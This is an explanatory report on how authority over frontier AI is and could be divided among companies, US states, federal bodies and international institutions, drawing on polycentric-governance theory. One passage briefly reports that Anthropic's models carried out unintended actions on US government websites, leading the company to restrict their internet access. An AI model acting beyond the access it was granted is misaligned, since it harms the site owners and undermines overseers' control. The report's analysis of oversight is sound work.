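# Layered and polycentric governance of AGI, with separation of powers and proportionate precaution

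## What is to be governed and who decides now

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, company policies and informal norms that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One branch deals with the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that may follow. Its central dispute is whether authority over these systems should belong to the companies that build them, a national regulator, a world agency, or several bodies that each do part of the job. Dividing authority among several bodies is familiar outside AI. Constitutions split power between legislatures, governments and courts, aviation authorities put several checks between a design fault and a crash, and towns along a river often manage its water together without a single authority in charge. Whether anything similar could work for AI depends first on what the systems are and who makes decisions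 about them now.

### AGI and frontier developers

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, reserves the term for systems that could also edit their own code to become steadily more intelligent. It places them between narrow AI, which ranges from cancer diagnosis to chatbots, and a superintelligence that would set its own goals beyond human control. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a dozen overlapping terms, including "strong AI" and "human-level AI". If a legal duty began when a company built AGI, its start date would depend on the definition, and the company would have reason to argue that it had not built AGI yet.

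Lawmakers can use a numerical threshold to define frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations) to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A regulator can check this figure fairly easily, but it measures how much computation went into training and is only a weak indicator of what the finished model can do.

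At the end of 2026 the best models do skilled professional work in many fields, but unevenly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest ones on 206 tasks from eleven domains, including chip design, biology, law and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same article credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, with finding 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. These results don't settle whether any current system is AGI, since a ranking compares models with one another, but they do show that systems in need of oversight already exist.

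New models also come out quickly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models between January and mid-November 2026, twelve of them in the last six weeks, according to the Hindi newspaper article *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026).

### Six functions, and a medicine

Overseeing a dangerous product involves several jobs, as the licensing of a medicine shows. Suppose a company wants to sell a new heart drug in the United States. Congress wrote the statute that requires proof of safety and effectiveness, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes the detailed rules. The company tests the drug on patients at its own expense and submits the data, which FDA scientists re-examine. The FDA then grants or refuses permission to sell. Its inspectors visit factories, and the government can ask a court to order a drug seized or its sale halted. If the FDA refuses permission,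 the company can seek a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and the manufacturer report illnesses among patients, and the FDA looks for the cause.

The six governance functions are writing rules, testing, permitting, enforcing, reviewing decisions and investigating incidents. They don't each need a separate institution. The FDA takes part in all six and dominates several, but it does not have sole control, because Congress can change the law, the company has to produce the evidence, and a judge can overrule the agency.

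### Who holds the functions in AI

Developers of frontier AI make most of the decisions about how their models are governed. They write their own safety policies, run the first tests, decide on release and watch for misuse afterwards. They also decide who gets access to which models. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it has approved. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its own verification programmes, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes. Deciding who may use a dangerous tool is a form of licensing, and here company staff do it. Developers also investigate themselves. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that when Anthropic's models misused government websites, Anthropic itself discovered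 the incidents, told the White House and the agencies, and cut back some of the models' internet access during testing.

Company boards and outside evaluators are supposed to check the developer. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The Accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers: controls on the model during training and use, an internal team that verifies the controls, a third-party auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the audits and makes management fix the problems found. Much of this is still planned. The companies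 have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The evaluators are also in a weak position, because the large developers can limit their access or stop using them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* makes this point about the independent firms whose work the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting.

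Governments also test AI, on a small scale and mostly out of public view. AP compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets standards. The American counterpart for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British equivalent. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. An executive order of June 2026 created a review window before release and a set of classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*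 reports. There is also no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even when the task is to book a flight, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told AP. Older methods check whether the final booking is right, and so miss serious mistakes made along the way.

AI differs most from medicine in whether a developer needs permission to release a product. Some administration officials had likened the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes the final order as saying that nothing in it authorises mandatory government licensing or preclearance. Developers can choose whether to submit a model for review before release. The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, but in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, the order leaves the decision to release with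 the company.

More bodies can enforce rules on AI than can grant permission for it, and they are active. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies have a national security obligation to notify those affected by security incidents and repair the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the force's statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement. It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that failed to notify those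 affected.

American states mainly write rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said the states stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He withdrew his own bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. Under the bill, developers would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and staff who spoke up about problems would have legal protection. The federal executive disputes the states' right to do much of this and has a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

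Courts can strike down a state's AI law or an agency's order, and sometimes the prospect of such a ruling may be enough to change the law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law built around notices before any judge had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought. But a company's decision to release a model is not an official act, so nobody can appeal it as a drug maker can appeal an FDA decision. Someone the model harms can sue, but only after the harm has occurred.

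The public holds any of the six functions directly only where it can vote on a measure. In one exit poll at the 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These restrictions may slow the growth of computing power, but they give voters no say over what a company trains in a data centre or when it puts the result on sale.

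Finally, international bodies write norms that mostly bind nobody. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred others had joined none. Its other example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted, also in 2024. In the compact, states commit to bringing their own technology laws into line with international law, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

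### Chesterman on who holds power

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, drew that contrast in a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Maas treats existing treaties, forums and standards as a regime complex, meaning overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. He sees some good in this arrangement because the institutions can experiment and learn from one another, and he declines on principle to offer a single blueprint.

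Chesterman objects that Maas's book uses "we" more than 400 times, often to say what "we" should do about AI. Explaining why "we" need global governance, he argues, does not explain why the people with power would create it. In his view, a small number of private companies make the four decisions that matter most: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The same firms also control the industry's bottlenecks, from computing power and cloud services to the models themselves. Maas acknowledges a strong private-sector role, but mainly as participation in state-run institutions, and Chesterman finds Maas's few lines on regulatory capture (an overseer coming to serve those it oversees) inadequate to the problem. He acknowledges that Maas might reply that his subject is the technology, not its owners.

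Chesterman's account fits the facts better, at least for the United States, where no authority has to approve any of his four decisions in advance. He recognizes that states still have some power. US export controls on advanced chips, for example, limit who can train a frontier model. But he points out that such power depends on who is in government. The Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain models (the learned numbers that make a model work) in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Concentration also helps governments that want to regulate frontier AI, because they have only a handful of companies to deal with, fewer than most regulators of dangerous industries do.

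Moving all the decisions from the companies to a government would not solve the problem either. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a broad power to shut down models might stop a safety incident efficiently but would also let an administration silence a company whose models produce content it dislikes. Cato wants clear thresholds and a judge to hear the case. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous than Cato does could still accept its argument against such broad discretion.

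### The design question

The question is how to divide the six functions so that no single error or ambition decides the outcome, while still allowing decisions to be made. A tester may miss a dangerous ability that nobody else is looking for. A chief executive may want to beat a rival to market, or a president may want to punish a critic. Giving more bodies a say would help guard against all of these, but it would slow decisions. If five authorities each took a month to review a release, one after another, the model would wait five months, whereas four companies released twelve models in six weeks of autumn 2026.

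Four ideas offer partial answers, and people often confuse them. Polycentric governance concerns how many independent centres of authority there are. Layered oversight concerns how many successive checks a hazard has to get past. Separation of powers concerns who holds which function. Proportionate precaution concerns how strict a measure should be, given the possible harm and how uncertain it is.

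An arrangement can have a lot of one feature, whether layering, polycentricity, separation of powers or precaution, and very little of another. The White House Accord provides four checks in series, but the company staffs the first two, hires the third and draws the fourth from its own board, so there are layers with very little separation of powers. The American states are fifty separate centres, but on frontier AI they mostly do the same job of writing rules. The FDA is strict, but it alone makes the decision that matters most to a drug company.

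## Governance by many centres of authority

Polycentric governance is government by several formally independent centres of authority that take account of one another under some shared rules. The American states are clearly independent of one another in this sense, since California's government, for example, does not answer to New York's. Whether they take account of one another under shared rules is harder to judge, because it depends on how they behave towards each other and towards the federal government.

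### From city government to fisheries

The idea comes from a dispute over how to run American cities. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom wrote an essay on the subject with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, which Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). Reformers complained that big urban areas had too many governments, with overlapping cities, counties and special districts. They wanted a single large one, or "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that many governments could work coherently if they competed, signed contracts with each other and had some way to settle disputes. Whether they did so in a given place was "an empirical question", and the three men did not favour either form in advance.

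Much of their reasoning concerned scale. A region needs several boundaries because no single one suits every problem. A playground matters to one neighbourhood, but the smog that settles on Pasadena forms across southern California. No single city could control it, so responsibility moved to county districts and then increasingly to the state. Ideally, the body making a decision would have a territory that covers the people affected and no one else, and all of them would have a say. This fails when a city discharges its sewage downstream, because the people who receive it have no vote there. It also fails in Gargantua, where three million residents decide on one neighbourhood's playground.

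The essay also distinguished providing a service from producing it. Lakewood, a suburb that became a city in 1954, bought most of its services from Los Angeles County. Under this plan, a city could buy policing by the patrol car, at a price that included support staff, and so decide how much policing it wanted without running a police force. Similarly, a small state could require tests of an AI model and pay a better-equipped laboratory to run them.

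Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and a winner of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, applied the idea to fisheries, forests and irrigation. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she traced her interest to a group of water producers in California and observed that human institutions produce "destructive and perverse" outcomes as well as good ones. Later writers have sometimes been less careful. A commentary from UC Davis criticizes the reflex of assuming that polycentric systems are good, when the useful question is which structures work in which settings.

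The fullest answer so far is a model by Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby, a chapter of Carlisle's *Governing Complexity* (2018). They start from the same two-part definition and add seven conditions that make a polycentric system more likely to work. The centres should try different rules, operate at different levels and across political borders, and together have authority over the whole area of the problem. They should also be bound by some general rules, have places to meet and learn from each other, be accountable to the public, and have several ways of settling disputes, both formal and informal. Carlisle and Gruby say that no existing system meets all these conditions and that meeting them would not guarantee success. Carlisle's study of a reef fishery in Palau found that the system fell short partly because it lacked some of these conditions.

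### Four ideas that resemble it

Under decentralisation, a central government hands down some of its authority and can take it back. The British government, for example, suspended the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2002 and governed the region directly until 2007. In a polycentric system, the centres hold authority in their own right. But formal independence may not be enough because, as Carlisle and Gruby point out, a central government can control nominally free local bodies through money and reporting requirements.

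Federalism is narrower than polycentric governance. The political scientist William Riker, whom Vincent Ostrom quotes, defined federalism as two levels of government over the same land and people, each with at least one area of authority of its own and some guarantee of its autonomy. A polycentric system also includes bodies that cut across these levels, such as an agency that manages a river flowing through several states. The United States is federal by Riker's definition, but it has no such cross-cutting agency for AI.

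In multi-level governance, several tiers of government share decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is a single law that divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities. Polycentric governance overlaps with this a good deal, but its centres can also be neighbouring authorities of equal rank, or private bodies.

Governance is fragmented when its centres fail to adjust to one another. Carlisle and Gruby cite research which found that authorities in China's Pearl River basin competed intensely for resources and had little incentive to cooperate, which made them less effective and less able to adapt. The researchers called this system polycentric, but "fragmented" seems the better word.

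Any body with considerable independence to make rules in its field can be a centre of authority, even if it is not a government. Carlisle and Gruby include, for example, the "harbor gangs" of Maine, groups of lobster fishers who make and enforce unwritten rules about who may fish where. Frontier developers easily qualify, since they write their own safety policies and decide when to release a model. An AI regime could therefore be polycentric even if companies held most of the power in it.

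### Police, lobsters and their limits

The best-known evidence comes from studies of police. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' belief that one large force would serve a city better than many small ones. In Indianapolis they compared three suburbs that had their own small police forces with nearby city neighbourhoods that had similar residents and housing but relied on the large city force. The matching helped to separate the effect of the police force from the effect of wealth. They asked residents about crimes they had suffered, how fast the police came and how well the police did their work. The small forces did as well or better on most measures. Similar studies followed in other cities. According to Carlisle and Gruby, the decade's results strongly supported the 1961 essay, because polycentric areas regularly did better than centralised ones on efficiency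 and on some measures of effectiveness, such as responsiveness.

These results are good evidence about police patrols but weaker evidence about specialised services, which small forces often shared or obtained from larger bodies. A crime laboratory needs costly equipment and rare skills. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren noted that states rather than towns tend to run prisons, and the same reasoning explains why. Testing a frontier model for its ability to help build a weapon is more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a street. Residents can also see whether a patrol car arrives, but they have no comparable way to judge a safety test.

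Lessons from fisheries and irrigation systems may also be hard to apply to AI. In Maine's lobster fishery, harbour gangs control access and make some of the daily rules, while the state protects breeding lobsters and has stepped in when local failures threatened the stock. This works partly because the fishers know one another, can spot a stranger's traps and expect to meet the same people next season. If they set a bad rule, their own catch falls and they can change it. Most people whom an AI model might harm will never meet its developers and cannot watch them train it. The developers are few and follow each other closely, so they might manage some mutual restraint, but they would be agreeing on risks that fall largely on other people.

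Having many centres of authority can also leave nobody responsible. Carlisle and Gruby cite a study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Each could neglect its duties, expecting another to act, and citizens didn't know whom to blame.

### The argument and irreversible mistakes

The general argument for many centres has four premises. Nobody knows the best rules in advance, so it helps to have several authorities try different ones. Elinor Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* treats policies as experiments for this reason. People close to a problem know things that a distant authority doesn't. Authorities can watch each other's results, copy what works and drop what doesn't. And if one authority fails, the others remain in place. If these premises are true, a polycentric system should improve over time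 and should rarely fail everywhere at once.

Ostrom illustrated the last premise with a calculation that Carlisle and Gruby quote. Suppose every new fishing policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If a single agency governs a whole coast, that is the chance that a new policy will fail along all of it. If three independent authorities each govern a stretch, the chance that all three policies will fail is one in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10).

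The calculation assumes that a failure stays where it happens. With three authorities, the chance that at least one policy fails is 1 − (9/10)³, or about 27%. On the coast this is tolerable, because one stretch can have a few bad years while the other two carry on. But if each authority could approve an AI system on its own, and one wrong approval could cause a catastrophe everywhere, the relevant risk would be 27%, nearly three times the risk with a single authority. If all three had to approve, a catastrophe would require all three to be wrong, and the risk would fall to one in a thousand, provided their errors were independent. For irreversible harms, the number of centres therefore matters less than whether any one of them can approve a system alone or any one of them can block it.

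The experimental premise is weakened in the same way. An experiment is useful only if people survive it and have time to learn from it, and mutual correction depends on the same conditions. The premise about local knowledge holds up better, but such knowledge matters less here, because a model that can help design a pathogen can do so in New York as well as in California, and the people who know most about the model work for its developer. Local knowledge still matters a great deal for how schools, hospitals and police forces use AI. Mistakes there are usually limited and reversible, so the case for many centres is much stronger.

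A single authority might not be safe either, since its mistakes would also apply everywhere and nobody else would have the power to stop them. Some frontier rules are safe to experiment with. For example, if one state requires incident reports within three days and another within fifteen, the worst likely result is a poor report.

### California and New York

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it became law.

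New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She and legislative leaders used California's law as their framework, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The original bill identified developers by how much they spent on computing. The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, instead uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The change was meant to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

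The two states' laws still differ in some ways. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York kept a much shorter deadline for incident reports. New York also gave rule-making power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
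| Large developers | More than $500 million annual revenue | Same |
| Main duty | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Publish safety protocols |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York changed its law because of what California had done, without any order from above, which is real mutual adjustment. A large developer can use one safety plan in both states with some edits, and a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline will usually meet California's. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

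But New York copied California's thresholds before anyone could know how well they worked, so it was not learning from California's results. California's law was also a compromise with industry. As the states' laws become more alike, less can be learned by comparing them. Judged by Carlisle and Gruby's conditions, the arrangement is strongest on shared rules and weakest on scope, because no state covers the whole problem and no permanent body brings the states together.

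New York may soon diverge from California again. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a much stronger bill that two state legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, introduced in late October 2026. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have not released a product. These companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated and submit to examination by state-licensed examiners. A state office could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

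Those last powers go well beyond transparency. A limit on training could slow a company in San Francisco whose employees and neighbours have no vote in New York. But a catastrophe that began in California could reach New Yorkers, who have no vote there. By the reasoning of the 1961 essay, both cases would have the same fault, because some of the people affected have no say in the decision. The essay's usual remedy is a body with a wider territory, here the federal government.

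### Pre-emption

Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. Congress can pre-empt state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. By March 2026 supporters had failed twice to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation and were trying to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren had warned that when a local dispute goes up to a larger government, other interests tend to enter the settlement.

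In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which created the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Such financial pressure can leave a state independent only on paper. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify such laws within 90 days, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed that review among several stalled steps in May 2026. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

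In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework that would let states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, their child protection rules and their authority over where data centres are built. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the framework as saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". That restriction would cover the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

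In June, a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the states more in return for a three-year freeze on their rules about how companies build AI. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

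Supporters of pre-emption first point to the cost of complying with different state rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes" that would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead, in the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, points out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He told a panel in December 2026 that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state, as Keith reports. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. However, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects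 from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

The cost argument is strong when laws contradict each other, because a company cannot comply with both. It is much weaker when one law is stricter, since a company can follow the stricter one everywhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act differ mostly in strictness, and their main duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million, so they place little burden on small firms. The argument from national interest is better. Catastrophic risk and national security cross state lines, and it would be odd for New York's legislature to decide how fast American companies may train their models.

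Opponents answer that the alternative to state law has usually been no law. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose trials give Congress something to build on, and says of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and give the federal government catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the division that follows from the scale argument, but it works only if the federal government does its part. A freeze that came before a strong federal law would remove binding duties without replacing them.

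Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause into a floor, overriding only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By the end of the month, Obernolte had not signed on and Trahan had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues suggest that the states may move faster than Congress anyway, since Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments.

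A federal floor seems the better design for transparency and reporting, where a stricter state can do little harm and may discover something useful. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would also give companies a common standard in practice. But a floor would leave in place much of the patchwork of state laws that Schruers objects to, and someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, companies must give a warning sooner under New York's 72-hour deadline than under California's 15-day one, but their first report may be less accurate. A state limit on computing power is a harder case. The FRONTIER Act's original clause covers transparency, audits and incident reports, so it might not cover a limit like the one in the RAISE Act 2.0, and the dispute would probably go to the courts.

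## One international authority or many

Congress can override a state's AI law, and a federal court can decide what Congress meant. But if the United States and China adopt conflicting rules for frontier models, nobody has similar power over them, and a model that one country permits can harm people in the other. Some researchers, governments and company heads have therefore proposed a world authority for the most dangerous AI. Others expect more from the treaties, forums and standards bodies that already deal with AI, or doubt that the major powers would obey anything stronger.

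### Lessons from trade, climate and landmines

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked to earlier treaties for guidance. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised, because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental policy is much less centralised, because governments have signed hundreds of separate agreements. Cihon and colleagues call any such patchwork fragmented, even if its members cooperate well.

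A central institution has more power over both its members and neighbouring institutions. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. It thus worsened climate change while governments tried to limit it through other treaties. Treaties did not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme, and the conflict lasted nearly three decades. The WTO is so much stronger that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues cite this as evidence of the WTO's power, but it also suggests that a strong AI agency might discourage other bodies from adopting useful rules of their own.

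Centralisation also saves money and makes it easier to take part. Governments pay for travel, monitoring and reports many times over because there are so many environmental agreements, and poor countries find this hardest. The same thing is happening in AI. Charities cannot send people to every meeting, and each new body needs its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce.

The first argument against centralisation is that treaties can take too long. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. At that pace, if governments had started negotiating an AI treaty when OpenAI released GPT-4, in March 2023, it would take effect in 2034. Talks also take longer with more participants. In 1947, 19 countries agreed in eight months to cut tariffs by 26%, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, needed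 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Negotiations over a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or know much more about it, and both are true of AI.

Central institutions can be brittle, too. A single body is a convenient target for lobbyists, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Lobbying is also a problem in a patchwork of institutions, because powerful companies, unlike their critics, can send people to every forum. Old institutions are also hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s when it tried to reform how it makes rules. And if a flagship AI agency failed in public, governments might lose faith in better proposals that came later. Regular renegotiation and clauses that make rules expire would help.

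Treaty negotiators usually have to choose between many members and strict rules. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, though it later left. This dilemma may be milder for frontier AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a handful have companies that train frontier models, so a strict agreement among those few could cover most of the danger, although they also have the most to lose from it.

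Where there are many institutions, governments can go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body suits them. This could count for or against having many institutions. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic for a better cause, and got a ban by leaving the established weapons talks for a new treaty. Coordination could also favour either side, because it is easier within a single institution but separate bodies sometimes manage it by themselves. The WTO grew out of an earlier tariff agreement and many regional and bilateral treaties, although this took decades.

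Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do better than a patchwork of institutions, but that a bad one governments were stuck with would be worse. They also warn that the structure of the institutions may not be the real problem. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the start, and they may simply have formalized power that already existed. For now, the researchers recommend watching the patchwork to see whether its members contradict each other, help each other and fill gaps.

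### The regime complex in 2026

Governments have not yet agreed on anything to replace the patchwork, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* proposes describing the patchwork by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. In 2025 Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. They found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). The weak division of labour matters most here, because a hundred institutions could supervise a great deal only if they split up testing, permission and investigation instead of all doing much the same job.

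The UN estimate that Chesterman cites suggests that most states also have little part in any of it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments still make the final decisions in these forums, even when companies and charities attend. This is compatible with Chesterman's view that companies hold the real power, because the commitments governments negotiate there are not binding.

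Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied fifteen institutions and documents in June 2026. They recorded who may join each one and gave it one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored the aims in each founding text by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, the UN's new AI bodies scored 0, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, scored +2.

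From this they conclude that WAICO fills an empty position. Western-led bodies mostly admit countries that share their values and concentrate on rights and safety, while WAICO would admit any sovereign state and concentrate on development. The contrast is real, but the method exaggerates it. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every country and scored +1, so the position was not quite empty. The index also treats rights and safety as a single pole, so the score would not show if a government worried a great deal about catastrophic accidents and very little about civil liberties. China's 2025 action plan does list "safety and controllability" among its principles.

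On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This took one year from the first announcement, far less time than Kyoto took, but it is easier to agree quickly on AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" than on limits to what anyone may build. Guey and colleagues expected WAICO to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries would form a common position and carry it into other forums. The founding members named so far fit that role better than that of a regulator of frontier AI.

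The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules. Secretary-General António Guterres does not seem to regard WAICO as a rival. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative.

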